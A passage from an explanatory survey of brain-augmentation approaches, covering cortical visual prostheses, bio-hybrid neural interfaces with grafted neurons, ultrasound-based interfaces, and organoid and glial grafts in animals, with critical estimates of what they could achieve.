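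The Intracortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP) has more electrodes than any of these. In 2022, its first participant, Brian Bussard, received 25 wireless chips with 400 electrodes in total. *The Next Frontier for Brain Implants Is Artificial Vision* (Mullin, 2024) describes the resulting sight as very limited. The second participant received 512 electrodes, and the third received 544 in May 2026 (Illinois Tech, *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis*, 2026). Illinois Tech says the device helps participants navigate and do basic visual tasks.

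A device placed earlier in the visual pathway has done more with a comparable amount of hardware. *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters* describes a chip with 1,500 light sensors under the retina. Without a training period, one of three patients could name fruit and cutlery and read whole words in large letters. The chip relies on surviving retinal cells to pass the image on through the usual pathway. A cortical implant bypasses the processing along that pathway and has to imitate its results.

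Phosphenes don't simply combine like the pixels of a screen. Yoshor (2020), in *Abstracts from the Fourth Bioelectronic Medicine Summit*, describes getting around this by stimulating electrodes one after another to trace a shape, as a finger might draw a letter on someone's palm.

Neuralink's Blindsight, the best-known cortical implant, has not yet been implanted in a person. It would turn images from a camera on a pair of glasses into pulses for the visual cortex. On 3 December 2026, Musk posted that the first implant was "coming soon". Pplware's *Como Elon Musk quer devolver a visão aos cegos* found no announcement of a human implant at that point and no registered trial for restoring vision. It also reports that the target slipped from 2025 to 2026. In 2024, the US regulator granted Blindsight its "breakthrough device" label, which speeds up review but doesn't mean approval. The published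 evidence comes from monkeys, one of which reacted to artificial flashes about two times in three, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

Neuralink hasn't disclosed the clinical device's specifications. Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company wants to reach a deep fold of the visual cortex to cover more of the visual field. Musk promises low resolution at first, "like Atari graphics", and perhaps better than natural sight later. He also says the device will work for people born blind. The ICVP team accepts only volunteers who had at least ten years of normal or near-normal sight, so its results can't be used to check that claim.

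Fine and Boynton's simulation gives a reason to doubt that more electrodes will bring sharp vision. Each neuron in the visual cortex responds to a small patch of the visual field, and the model adds up the patches of all the cells an electrode excites to predict the spot of light a person sees. The long side of a patch has a spread of 0.16 + 0.08E degrees, where E is its distance in degrees from the centre of gaze. At ten degrees, the spread is 0.96 degrees, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. A smaller electrode cannot make the spot finer than the patches of the cells beneath it. Natural vision gets its detail from the pattern of activity across cells that respond to different edges, or to light rather than dark, but a pulse excites all of these cells together.

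The model's predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the thresholds and brightness ratings of real participants, which is good support for its account of single spots. Its forecast for dense arrays goes well beyond those data, and a device that could fire chosen cells separately might escape the limit. Still, a University of Washington news release (2024) calls Musk's forecast "unrealistic at best". Philip Troyk, who leads the ICVP, told IEEE Spectrum that such a device would at best supplement a cane and a guide dog. But he found one of Musk's promises plausible. Bussard's type of implant has already let a patient use infrared sensing to locate people in a room, although infrared goggles would do the same for a sighted person.

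### Why a thought is harder to deliver than a flash

Different places along the inner ear correspond to different pitches, places in the touch cortex to different parts of the body's surface, and places in the visual cortex to different parts of the visual field. The order is much the same in everyone, so an engineer can look up roughly where to stimulate and then ask the patient what they perceived.

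Nobody knows which neurons an exocortex would have to fire to deliver a fact, such as that water expands when it freezes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brains have no standard format for such content, because each one develops its own representations from its own experiences. Recordings from single neurons are consistent with this. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quiroga and colleagues (2005) found cells in epilepsy patients that fired for many different pictures of one actress. Neighbouring cells may respond to something unrelated, and another patient may have no equivalent cell in the same place.

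At a coarser scale, people's brains are more alike. Huth and colleagues scanned seven people while they listened to stories and found that related words activated similar regions in all of them (*Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, 2016). But each point in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. A shared map at that scale might one day help a device nudge someone towards a topic such as food, but it wouldn't distinguish "water expands when it freezes" from "water contracts when it freezes".

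The patterns can also change over time within one brain. Schoonover and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded how neurons in mice responded to the same smells over several weeks. After about a month, a program trained on the first day's activity could barely tell the smells apart. Not every area drifts this much, and T15's speech signals were far more stable. But a device that wrote a concept using last month's pattern could write something else, and the user would struggle to notice the error.

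Even a perfect code for activity wouldn't be enough to give someone knowledge of a fact, because the fact must be stored, probably in the strengths of a great many synapses, and the activity that stimulation produces soon passes. Carefully timed pulses can strengthen the links between two sites, as Hu and colleagues describe in rats, but this changes a whole connection at once. Stimulation to improve memory aims only to help the brain store or recall what it has already encountered.

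The alternative is to make up a code and let the brain learn it. Hu and colleagues review animal studies that did this. Rats learned to find water using stimulation pulses whose rate depended on an infrared sensor, and mice learned to navigate a three-by-three grid using pulses that signalled a target's direction and distance. In some of these experiments, animals did better with vision and stimulation together than with either alone. None of the codes closely copied a natural sensation, so the brain can evidently attach meaning to an arbitrary signal.

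Where the signal arrives seems to matter. One monkey that learned cues through its touch cortex could not use stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex, an area that combines information from several senses. An animal may need to feel a signal to learn it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two other monkeys learned four different instructions sent to the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. The animals learned to interpret cues over days to months of rewarded practice, rather than receiving direct knowledge of where the water was.

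### Do people need a faster way in?

Bostrom also argues that, even if engineers solved the coding problem, a direct input would not relieve the bottleneck, because the eyes already bring in far more data than the mind can use.

The human optic nerve has about a million axons. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch and colleagues (2006) measured the output of guinea pig retinas and scaled it up by the number of cells. They estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits per second, ten times Vinge's guess. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in roughly 25 bits per second, assuming one bit per character of English, or 1/400,000 of what the nerve can carry. A screen could show the words a hundred times faster, but the reader wouldn't be able to follow them.

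The eyes are also served by a large area of cortex that is already very good at extracting meaning from their signals. Bostrom argues that sending the brain more data would do little for thinking or learning unless the brain also became better at interpreting it. The results so far support his argument. The largest implants in the human visual cortex have about 500 electrodes, far fewer than the optic nerve's million axons.

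Benson-Tilsen, in *Prosthetic connectivity*, accepts much of this. He regards a compass or an infrared overlay sent to the brain as very expensive augmented reality, nowhere near worth surgery. Feeding in text one word at a time would probably be much like listening to an audiobook. His reply concerns data in forms that the senses are poorly suited to receive, regardless of how much information they can carry.

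An ordinary colour image has about three numbers for each point on a flat surface, because the eye has three kinds of colour sensor. Some data have ten or a hundred numbers for each point. A neural network may have thousands of internal activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its answer, and these have no natural layout in space. A screen could display them as thousands of small squares of varying brightness, but Benson-Tilsen expects this to look like static. The viewer would have to find the relevant squares and keep looking at them, and each eye movement would send a square's signal to different neurons.

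An implant could send each number to the same few neurons every time. Other parts of the brain could then learn when to use that input, without having to search the visual field for it. The data could also go to an area less specialised for vision than the early visual cortex. He offers this only as a possibility, and wonders whether any such input would raise intelligence by several standard deviations.

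The animal experiments support the first step of his argument, since rats and mice did learn signals sent to fixed neurons. But they learned only one or two quantities, not thousands, and a value that stays constant might stop being felt within a minute, as a steady touch does. A device can also send each signal to a fixed place without surgery. Sotala and Valpola cite a display worn on the tongue that turns images into patterns of touch, which users first feel as a tickle and later as something like sight.

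A fair test would give two groups the same high-dimensional data and the same months of practice, with one group receiving the data through the eyes or skin and the other through an implant. If the implant group learned to spot patterns that the other group missed, Benson-Tilsen would be right that the format of the input had limited people. The implant group would still have to interpret those patterns with their existing brains, so Bostrom's objection would still apply to that step.

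## Using living cells and engineered molecules as connectors

Every electrode that enters the cortex destroys some of the tissue it is meant to record from or stimulate. Max Hodak, a former president of Neuralink who now runs Science Corporation, writes in the company's 2024 essay *Biohybrid neural interfaces* that killing 10,000 cells to record from 1,000 may be worth it for someone with a serious injury. At that ratio, which is only an illustration, recording from a million neurons would kill ten million cells.

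An electrode also can't form synapses with neurons, as other neurons can. Hodak proposes putting living neurons between the electronics and the brain to make the connections.

### How a grown connection works

Technicians grow neurons outside the body and add a gene that makes them fire in response to light. They load the cells into a device, which a surgeon places on the surface of the cortex. Over the next few weeks, the cells grow axons and dendrites into the brain, where they form synapses.

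The design on Science Corporation's *Biohybrid* page places each grafted neuron between a tiny lamp and a recording electrode. The device writes to the brain by lighting the lamp, which makes the neuron fire a spike that travels along its axon into the brain. It reads from the brain by using the electrode to detect spikes that the brain's neurons trigger in the grafted one. The cell body stays in the device, which should keep the neuron from shifting against its electrode.

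A lamp could fire one chosen cell, which an electrode in brain tissue can rarely do. But that cell belongs to the graft, and it may form a thousand synapses with the brain, in places the designers don't control. They can choose the type of cell, though, and Hodak suggests grafting neurons that release dopamine or acetylcholine so that the device could deliver a particular chemical signal as well as an electrical one.

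### Ninety thousand neurons on a mouse's brain

The most detailed test comes from Science's own researchers, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior*, Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues describe a plate 5 millimetres square with about 118,000 wells, each just big enough for one neuron. They filled about 77 per cent of the wells, using about 90,000 neurons from mouse embryos. Then they replaced a piece of each mouse's skull with one of these plates, with the cells facing the brain.

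Three weeks later, an average of 52 per cent of the wells held neurons that glowed with a marker protein. Neurons injected through a needle usually do worse, with fewer than 25 per cent surviving, probably because the needle damages blood vessels and the cells in the middle of the clump run short of oxygen. The grafted cells grew through the pia, a thin membrane that normally keeps cells out of the brain. Most of their fibres stayed near the surface, but a few axons appeared throughout the depth of the cortex.

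To test whether the brain could use the graft, the researchers trained nine mice to report when a light had activated it. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, then chose the left or right port to show whether there had been a flash, and earned water for a correct choice. Five of the nine passed within three weeks. The pass mark corresponds to about 73 per cent correct for a mouse with no preference for either side. Six of seven mice with light-sensitive neurons of their own also passed. In both groups, the successful mice took between nine and ten days on average.

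None of the 12 control mice passed. Four had a plate treated with the gene-carrying virus but no cells, four had grafted cells without the light-sensitive gene, and four had no graft and a gene that doesn't respond to light in this way. Their failure makes it very likely that the mice that passed were detecting the graft's activity, not the light or its heat.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of how well the graft had connected. One lamp lit the whole graft, possibly producing hundreds of thousands of spikes, so the mice received only an on-or-off signal. Their best sessions averaged 0.25 bits per second. Brown and colleagues point out that a mouse can notice when just a few hundred neurons are stimulated, so most of the graft could have been useless. They could not measure what share of the grafted cells had formed synapses, and they acknowledge that the signal may have reached the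 brain another way.

### Layer zero, living electrodes and growing meshes

Neuralink received a US patent on a similar idea on 17 November 2026, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). In the patented design, neurons form a new layer, "layer zero", on top of the cortex. A camera reads the cells, which glow when active, and a light source makes them fire. Another version attaches the cells to electrodes.

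The patent's experiments, also in mice, tested both reading from the graft and writing to it. In the reading test, mice earned water by using the activity of selected grafted neurons to move a tone up or down. As a group, 11 mice beat chance by the third day of training. Writing was harder, and only three of seven mice learned to respond to light on the graft, after an average of 21 days.

Neuralink blames the four failures on the small number of cells that took up the light-sensitive gene. Brown and colleagues found that the number of light-sensitive cells didn't predict performance in their mice, but they had already excluded animals with poor uptake. How well each graft connected could explain the difference between mice, but neither group measured it. The two results also aren't fully independent, because Hodak and Alan Mardinly, who leads Science's work on the cells, are among the patent's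 12 inventors.

A graft on the surface mainly reaches the top of the cortex. D. Kacy Cullen's group at the University of Pennsylvania builds "living electrodes" to reach deeper tissue. *Development of optically controlled living electrodes* describes a soft gel cylinder with neurons at one end and their axons running along the inside. The researchers grow the axons to length in the laboratory and then insert the cylinder, so that the axons connect with deep tissue while light can still reach the cell bodies at the surface. In rats, the constructs survived and integrated with the cortex, and the researchers recorded their activity optically. The experiment was a proof of concept and didn't show that a rat could use the signals. Inserting a cylinder also displaces tissue, though the gel is much softer than silicon.

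Another way to avoid pushing hardware into a fully formed brain is to let the brain grow around soft electronics. In *Brain implantation of soft bioelectronics via embryonic development*, Sheng and colleagues (2025) laid a stretchable mesh of electrodes on the flat sheet of cells that becomes a frog embryo's brain. The sheet carried the mesh inside as it folded up, and the electrodes could record single neurons as the tadpole developed. This method wouldn't work for adults who volunteer for an exocortex, because their brains have already folded. Engineers could still grow a mesh into tissue in a dish and implant the two together.

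### How many links would a million neurons provide?

Hodak calculates that a million grafted neurons "might produce over a billion synapses". This overstates the number of separate messages, because a spike goes to all of a neuron's synapses. The number of links can't exceed the number of neurons that survive and connect:

links = N × s × c

N is the number of neurons in the graft, s is the share that survive, and c is the share of survivors with a connection the brain can use. For N = 1,000,000:

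| Share of survivors that connect | 25% survive | 50% survive | 70% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 10% | 25,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| 50% | 125,000 | 250,000 | 350,000 |

The survival rates have some support. Twenty-five per cent is a good result for injected cells, and Brown and colleagues put their rate at about 50 per cent. Seventy per cent is slightly high, since if their implants started with 77 per cent of wells full and ended with 52 per cent, about two-thirds of the cells survived.

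The connection rates are guesses. At the lowest rate, one per cent, about 600 of the roughly 61,000 neurons still visible on an average mouse implant would be connected. That is around the number a mouse can detect, so the behavioural results don't rule out even this rate.

On paper, the lowest figure in the table is more than double the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's N1. The highest is about 340 times the N1's count, but only a third of the million connections that Benson-Tilsen thinks an implant would need. Each link also needs its own lamp or electrode, or some other way to address it separately. The mouse implant had tens of thousands of living neurons but only one channel, because it had only one lamp. Science says it has made displays with lamps spaced about as closely as the wells, but the mouse implant did not use them.

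Space is another constraint. At the density of the mouse implant, a million neurons would cover about 280 square millimetres, or a square about 17 millimetres on each side. The layer of wells would take up about 4 cubic millimetres, several times the volume Hodak has in mind, so his device would need to pack neurons more tightly.

Electrode arrays have far fewer channels than a graft with 2,500 theoretical links, but people already use them in ways the graft has not yet matched. News India Times' *She lost her voice* reports that Paradromics' Connexus, with more than 400 electrodes, turns a 68-year-old woman's attempted speech into words that a computer reads aloud.

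### What people have received

The first purpose-built brain-computer interface implanted in a person, in 1996, was partly biological. Hodak's essay describes it as a small glass cone containing chemicals that encouraged neurons to grow inside. Those neurons were the patient's own, so the device showed that living fibres can grow into an implant in a human brain, but not that foreign neurons can connect an implant to the brain.

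Nobody had received a bio-hybrid interface with added neurons by late 2026. Science Corp's first brain device for people will be a pea-sized sensor with 520 electrodes and no living cells, according to The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* (2026). Murat Günel, a neurosurgeon at Yale, plans to rest it on the cortex of patients who already need their skulls opened, for instance to relieve swelling after a stroke. This will test whether the sensor is safe and can record from the brain's surface.

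In April 2026 Günel called a 2027 start for these tests "optimistic". In November, Hodak told Bloomberg that he hoped to test a device with living neurons in a person within 16 months, or by about March 2028, and that Science had chosen a disease, which he didn't name. *Max Hodak's brain-computer interface for 'form vision' raises $400m* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company now has the money to expand this work but is still designing the first trials. Hodak's date leaves little time to learn from the sensor before adding the cells.

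### Making the brain's own cells visible to ultrasound

Engineered molecules could connect a device to neurons already in the brain, without any new ones. An added gene makes these neurons produce a protein that either reveals their activity or makes them respond to an outside signal. Light is the best-developed signal, but ultrasound reaches much deeper into the brain.

Without added genes, ultrasound measures brain activity indirectly, through blood flow. Active neurons draw more blood, and moving blood cells change the echo. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) gives a resolution of about 100 micrometres. A cubic centimetre of brain contains a million cubes of that size, so the method could in principle provide a million channels without touching the tissue. But at the density of mouse cortex, each cube would contain an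 average of about 60 neurons. Blood flow also lags neural activity by one or two seconds, long enough for an ordinary speaker to say about three to five words.

A reporter protein might remove the delay. Mineault (2026) notes in *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch* that gene therapies could let ultrasound measure neural activity directly. One candidate reporter is the gas vesicle, a hollow protein shell that helps some microbes float. The trapped gas reflects sound strongly, and engineers can alter the shell so that its echo changes with the calcium that rushes into a neuron when it fires. Each cube would still average dozens of cells unless only a few of them received the gene.

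Writing with ultrasound uses a different protein, a channel that opens under pressure and makes the neuron more likely to fire. This technique, sonogenetics, could limit the effect to chosen cell types within the beam. Its speed depends on how quickly the channel responds, according to the synthetic biologist Logan Thrasher Collins, quoted in Neurotech Reports' *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms*. SonoNeu, a company that grew out of the Salk Institute, is coordinating a US government-funded programme to develop sonogenetic therapies, according to Santé log's *SonoNeu exits stealth*. Zhang considers systems that both read and write with ultrasound to be at the proof-of-concept stage.

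Merge Labs is the best-funded company taking this approach. It raised $252 million in its first round, with money from OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Its founders include Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech scientist known for his work on gas vesicles. The founders told Core Memory that they would first explore ultrasound together with proteins that strengthen neurons' signals (*OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*).

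The announcement describes an approach, and the human results behind it are older and more modest. Forest Neurotech, the non-profit that Merge grew out of, used ultrasound to detect brain signals linked to hearing in people with head injuries. Merge hasn't said publicly which medical or commercial uses it plans. Its device might still require surgery. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) describes sensors placed under the skull or behind a window in the bone, because bone distorts the sound, and puts solid results more than a decade away.

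### Rejection, growth and removal

Brown and colleagues avoided rejection by taking neurons from embryos of the same inbred strain as the mice that received them. No such donor exists for a person. Laboratories can turn a patient's own skin cells into neurons, but Science Corporation estimates that a graft made this way would take many months and cost over a million dollars per patient. The company would prefer a single line of stem cells edited so that no patient's immune system attacks them. But the immune system might also fail to attack one of these cells if it became infected or cancerous.

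The mice developed no tumours, but their grafts came from cells that were already neurons. A batch made from stem cells can include a few cells that keep dividing. *Donor-Derived Brain Tumor Following Neural Stem Cell Transplantation in an Ataxia Telangiectasia Patient* (Amariglio et al., 2009) describes a boy who had received injections of fetal neural stem cells. Four years after the first treatment, doctors found tumours that had grown from the donors' cells. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and modern laboratories screen their cells more carefully, but the case shows that an experiment lasting a few months is too short to rule out tumours.

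Wrong wiring may be harder to detect. Hodak says that doctors who have transplanted neural tissue into one or two patients consistently report no noticeable change. But *Transplantation of Embryonic Dopamine Neurons for Severe Parkinson's Disease* (Freed et al., 2001), a controlled trial, found that 15 per cent of transplant recipients later developed involuntary movements that persisted even after doctors reduced or stopped their medication. Researchers still debate the cause, and surgeons placed those grafts deep in the brain to replace missing dopamine. The mouse implants raise a different concern, because they contained mainly excitatory neurons. These make other cells fire, and too much excitation can cause seizures.

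Gene delivery is riskier with ultrasound than with a graft. Technicians can modify a graft's cells in the dish, check them and wash away the virus before surgery. Even so, Brown and colleagues occasionally saw labelled cells in the mice's own cortex and couldn't tell whether these had migrated from the wells or picked up leftover virus. The genes for ultrasound reporters and channels, by contrast, have to go into the patient's own neurons. The virus may also reach cells it was not meant for, doctors have no reliable way to remove the gene, and antibodies to the virus can rule out a second dose.

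A graft would also be hard to remove. When Brown and colleagues removed their plates after the experiment, the wells usually fractured and pulled out large pieces of cortex, because blood vessels and fibres had bound the wells to the cortex. Removing a better-connected graft is likely to do more damage. The electronics will probably wear out or become obsolete long before the neurons die, so a healthy person with such an implant might have to choose between keeping a failed or outdated device and losing part of their cortex.

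## Adding living brain tissue

The neurons in a bio-hybrid interface only carry signals between the brain and a machine. More living tissue might also do some of the thinking.

Surgeons could implant the new neurons in the skull, or engineers could keep tissue alive outside the body and link it to the brain through an interface. Either way, the tissue would probably start as stem cells, which can divide and turn into many other cell types. With the right nutrients, stem cells can form a brain organoid, a ball of brain-like tissue a few millimetres across.

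| | Tissue inside the skull | Tissue outside the body |
|---|---|---|
| Cell source | Stem cells, possibly the patient's own | Stem cells from anyone, since the patient's immune system can't reach them |
| Growth | Starts in a dish and continues in the brain | Continues for as long as the equipment can sustain it |
| Supply | The patient's blood vessels grow into the graft | Pumps deliver nutrients and oxygen |
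| Wiring | Axons grow into the brain and form synapses | Each link needs an electrode or lamp at both ends |
| Training | Signals from the rest of the brain | Stimulation that engineers design, and later signals from the brain |

An organoid grown outside the body has no blood vessels, so its centre runs short of oxygen and nutrients and can die. This limits how large the tissue can grow. *Applications of multiphoton microscopy in imaging cerebral and retinal organoids* explains that researchers began transplanting organoids into animals partly to solve this problem.

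### Human organoids in rat brains

In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022), Revah, Gore and colleagues injected human organoids into the touch cortex of rats three to seven days old. At that age, the fibres that bring touch signals to the cortex are still growing. The rats had no thymus, so their immune systems tolerated the human cells.

Two months later, brain scans showed grafts in 81 per cent of the animals. Rat blood vessels had grown into the tissue, which expanded ninefold over three months. *Role and limitation of cell therapy in treating neurological diseases* reports that grafts in newborn rats grew to fill about a third of a hemisphere. The neurons also matured more in a brain than in a dish, growing branches with about six times the total length at the same age.

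The grafts received signals from the rats' brains. When the researchers moved a rat's whiskers, 54 per cent of the human neurons they tested fired more, though this was only 13 neurons in three rats. The response peaked after about 0.65 seconds, whereas a rat's own touch cortex starts responding within a few hundredths of a second.

The grafts could also influence behaviour. Nine rats with grafts that fired in response to blue light earned water for licking while a blue laser was on, but not while a red one was. After 15 days, eight of the nine licked more in blue light. None of nine rats whose grafts lacked the light-sensitive gene learned to do this. As with Brown and colleagues' mice, the experimenters supplied a simple on-or-off signal, so the rats had learned to notice the graft's activity. The experiment didn't test whether the graft could compute anything for them.

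The grafts had no obvious cortical layers and lacked inhibitory neurons, which restrain the firing of other neurons. About 73 per cent of the recorded graft neurons joined in each burst of activity. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* reports that these bursts lined up with the host brain's slow waves under anaesthesia, which is a sign of integration, but neurons that mostly fire together can't carry many separate messages.

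Revah and colleagues found no problems with the rats' movement or memory, and reported no improvement either. *Author Correction* (Revah, Gore and colleagues, 2026) later replaced a duplicated image in the figure tracing the graft's axons, without changing any of these numbers.

### Organoids in an adult brain

A person seeking augmentation would be an adult, whose brain has already formed most of its long connections. In *Structural and functional integration of human forebrain organoids with the injured adult rat visual system*, Jgamadze, Lim and colleagues (2023) removed a piece of visual cortex from adult rats and filled the cavity with an organoid about 12 weeks old. They gave the rats a daily drug to prevent rejection. With the main cell line, 82.1 per cent of the grafts survived. Whole organoids did much better than the same tissue separated into single cells.

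A tracer virus injected into the eye passed from neuron to neuron and reached the graft, which showed that a chain of synapses connected the eye to the graft. The team then flashed a screen at anaesthetised rats and recorded from individual neurons.

| Tissue | Neurons that fired more after a flash |
|---|---|
| Graft after two months | 31 of 140 (22%) |
| Graft after three months | 7 of 33 (21%) |
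| Normal visual cortex | 22 of 30 (73%) |

Some graft neurons also responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as neurons in normal visual cortex do. The researchers didn't test whether the rats could see better.

The organoids had begun to form layers in the dish, but lost them after transplantation. Some of their axons grew into motor areas, where visual cortex normally sends few axons. The tracer virus marked neurons in the graft at 2.75 times the density found in normal visual cortex. Jgamadze and colleagues suggest that the graft had too many internal connections and had not yet pruned them. Human neurons mature slowly, so three months may have been too short. But in an earlier study by another group, human neurons were still immature after nine months, and only a quarter of those examined responded to light.

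*Multimodal monitoring of human cortical organoids implanted in mice reveal functional connection* reports that human grafts in adult mice responded to visual stimuli in the same way as the surrounding cortex. This would be an excellent result for repairing an injury, but a graft that only repeats the activity of the surrounding tissue would add very little as augmentation.

Isaac Chen, who led the adult rat study, thinks use in people is many years away, according to Live Science's *Rat brain injuries 'plugged' with lab-grown human minibrains in world-first experiment*.

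### Replacing the neocortex piece by piece

The neuroscientist Jean Hébert hopes to treat ageing by replacing the whole neocortex with young tissue. Antonio Regalado describes the plan in MIT Technology Review's *This researcher wants to replace your brain, little by little* (2024). Surgeons would replace one small piece at a time, waiting long enough between operations for the brain to move functions into the new tissue. Hébert points to patients with slow-growing tumours, whose brains sometimes shift a function such as language to another area as the tumour spreads.

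His laboratory tested an early step in *An In Vivo Platform for Rebuilding Functional Neocortical Tissue* (Quezada et al., 2023). The researchers filled cavities in the cortex of adult mice with a mixture of cells from mouse embryos. Blood was flowing through the grafts within a week. Within a month the neurons were active, and some responded to visual stimuli. The grafts had inhibitory neurons at normal densities, and the researchers could arrange the cells in layers. But the method used fresh embryonic cells from the same species, and a treatment for people would need a similar mixture made from stem cells.

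Hébert later joined the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research for the US government. Its Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue programme aims to restore abilities lost through stroke, injury or degenerative disease, not to make healthy people more intelligent. Replacing brain tissue would leave the cortex the same size, and each operation would remove synapses that store what the person has learned. That knowledge would be lost unless the brain had already copied it elsewhere.

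Surgeons have already put laboratory-grown neurons into people, though in small numbers and for a simpler task. *Phase I trial of hES cell-derived dopaminergic neurons for Parkinson's disease* (Tabar et al., 2025) reports on 12 patients who received up to 2.7 million cells on each side of the brain. Over 18 months, the team attributed no serious harm to the cells. The neurons supply dopamine to the tissue around them, so they probably don't need the precise connections that cortical neurons use to carry separate messages.

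### The mice with human glia

The best evidence that added cells can improve a healthy brain comes from *Forebrain Engraftment by Human Glial Progenitor Cells Enhances Synaptic Plasticity and Learning in Adult Mice* (Han et al., 2013). Han and colleagues transplanted human glia, but no neurons, into mice. Glia support neurons, and one type, the astrocyte, also influences how synapses work.

Han and colleagues injected immature human glia into newborn mice with weak immune systems. The glia came from fetuses of 17 to 22 weeks, according to *Astrocyte alterations in neurodegenerative pathologies and their modeling in human induced pluripotent*. The cells spread through the forebrain, and many became astrocytes, which kept their large human form. Calcium signals travelled through them three times as fast as through mouse astrocytes.

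As adults, these mice learned faster than ordinary mice in four tests. They were better at finding the exit from a maze and noticing that an object had moved, and they learned more quickly to associate a place or a tone with a mild shock. The American radio station WFDD gives the example of a normal mouse needing four or five attempts to learn a route that a mouse with human cells might learn on the second. The human astrocytes released a signalling protein that led neurons to put more receptors into their synapses, which made the synapses easier to strengthen.

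Some mice received glia from other mice instead, and they learned no faster than usual. This control makes it much more likely that the improvement came from the human cells rather than from the surgery or the extra glia. *Future think*, an opinion paper from 2015, treats the experiment as a step towards brain augmentation. But people already have human glia, so the mice given mouse glia are the closer model for a person given more human glia, and those mice did not learn faster.

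ZME Science reports that about 300,000 human glia grafted into a mouse grew to 12 million within a year and replaced nearly all of the mouse's own glia. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, the grafted human cells carried a mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease in people. The mutation was associated with better spatial learning in the mice, so a good maze score is a poor guide to how the same cells would affect a person. The researchers advise caution in interpreting such experiments.

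### A hundred million new neurons

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen suggests a more direct approach: growing more than 10⁸ neurons, or suitable stem cells, and putting them into a person's brain. A hundred million neurons is about 18 times the highest dose in the Parkinson's trial, counting both sides of the brain, but only 0.6 per cent of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex. At the density of cortical grey matter, they would form a ball about two centimetres across.

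Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the surgery would be complex and risky, and that nobody yet knows how to grow high-quality neurons outside the body. He adds that the arrangement of the cells may matter and would be hard to reproduce. Donor tissue might have the right arrangement, but he finds that option more gruesome and potentially risky. He also says that the new neurons might fail to integrate, or that thinking might depend more on long-distance communication than on the number of neurons.

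A reader who had researched the subject for several years thought he still underestimated the difficulty of wiring. When adults regrow axons after a brain injury, some connect to the wrong cells and leave the patient worse off. On this view, misconnected neurons are a bigger problem than missing ones, because a misconnected neuron can send unwanted signals to thousands of others, while one that fails to connect only takes up space.

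The animal studies give this objection some support. The grafts in adult rats sent axons to unexpected places, and the grafts in newborn rats fired in synchronised bursts. However, Revah and colleagues found no abnormal brain waves in their animals, so bad wiring doesn't always cause obvious problems. Those rats had the advantage of growing up with their grafts, and nobody has tested how a graft would affect an adult's reasoning.

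Doctors might be able to quieten a troublesome graft without removing it. In two rats, Jgamadze and colleagues used organoids with an added gene that let a drug reduce their neurons' activity. The graft became less active and the surrounding brain didn't change. Such a switch would also let researchers test augmentation fairly by comparing the same person with the graft active and suppressed.

### What brain size predicts

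Could anyone estimate the benefit in advance? People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.24. The predicted difference in IQ is

ΔIQ = r × 15 × ΔV / s

where r is the correlation, 15 is the number of IQ points in one SD, ΔV is the difference in volume and s is the SD of volume. For a difference of one SD, the prediction is 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points.

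If an average brain has a volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres with an SD of 120, and the number of cortical neurons rises in proportion to volume, one SD is about 1.6 billion neurons. Benson-Tilsen's minimum of 100 million neurons would be a sixteenth of that, with a predicted gain of 0.2 IQ points. His target of seven SDs in intelligence, or 105 points, would need 29 SDs of volume. This extra 3,500 cubic centimetres would make the brain almost four times its normal size.

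These figures don't predict the effect of a graft, because the correlation comes from comparing people born with different brains. Some of it may also reflect causes such as childhood nutrition that affect both volume and test scores. Comparing siblings removes many of these causes. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee et al., 2019) found a correlation of 0.18 within families, which suggests size has some effect, though a smaller one.

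Even if the link between brain size and intelligence were purely causal, it would not carry over to added tissue. A naturally larger brain has more of nearly everything, including white matter and blood vessels, and its owner spends childhood learning to use it. A graft adds cells in one place to an adult brain that already works without them. A relationship measured across the normal range of brain sizes also may not hold for a brain four times the usual size.

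The estimate could also be too low. Brain volume has a correlation of 0.24 with test scores, so it explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in them, and most of the difference in intelligence between people comes from other factors. A small graft in an area that limits a person's reasoning might improve that reasoning more than the graft's size suggests. Nobody yet knows whether such an area exists or where it would be.

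### Algernon's law

A more general reason to expect little from simply adding neurons is Algernon's law, named after Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation greatly raises the intelligence of a mouse and then of a man, before both decline. The law holds that if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change must have been neutral or harmful for reproduction. If intelligence is an advantage, any change that raises it must therefore have some other disadvantage or have been impossible for evolution to make.

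The law is a good reason to look for hidden drawbacks, but it leaves plenty of room for enhancement. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg suggest asking why evolution has not already produced a proposed enhancement. A good answer might be that conditions have changed, that people want something other than more offspring, or that evolution had no way to produce it. Benson-Tilsen's list includes all three answers.

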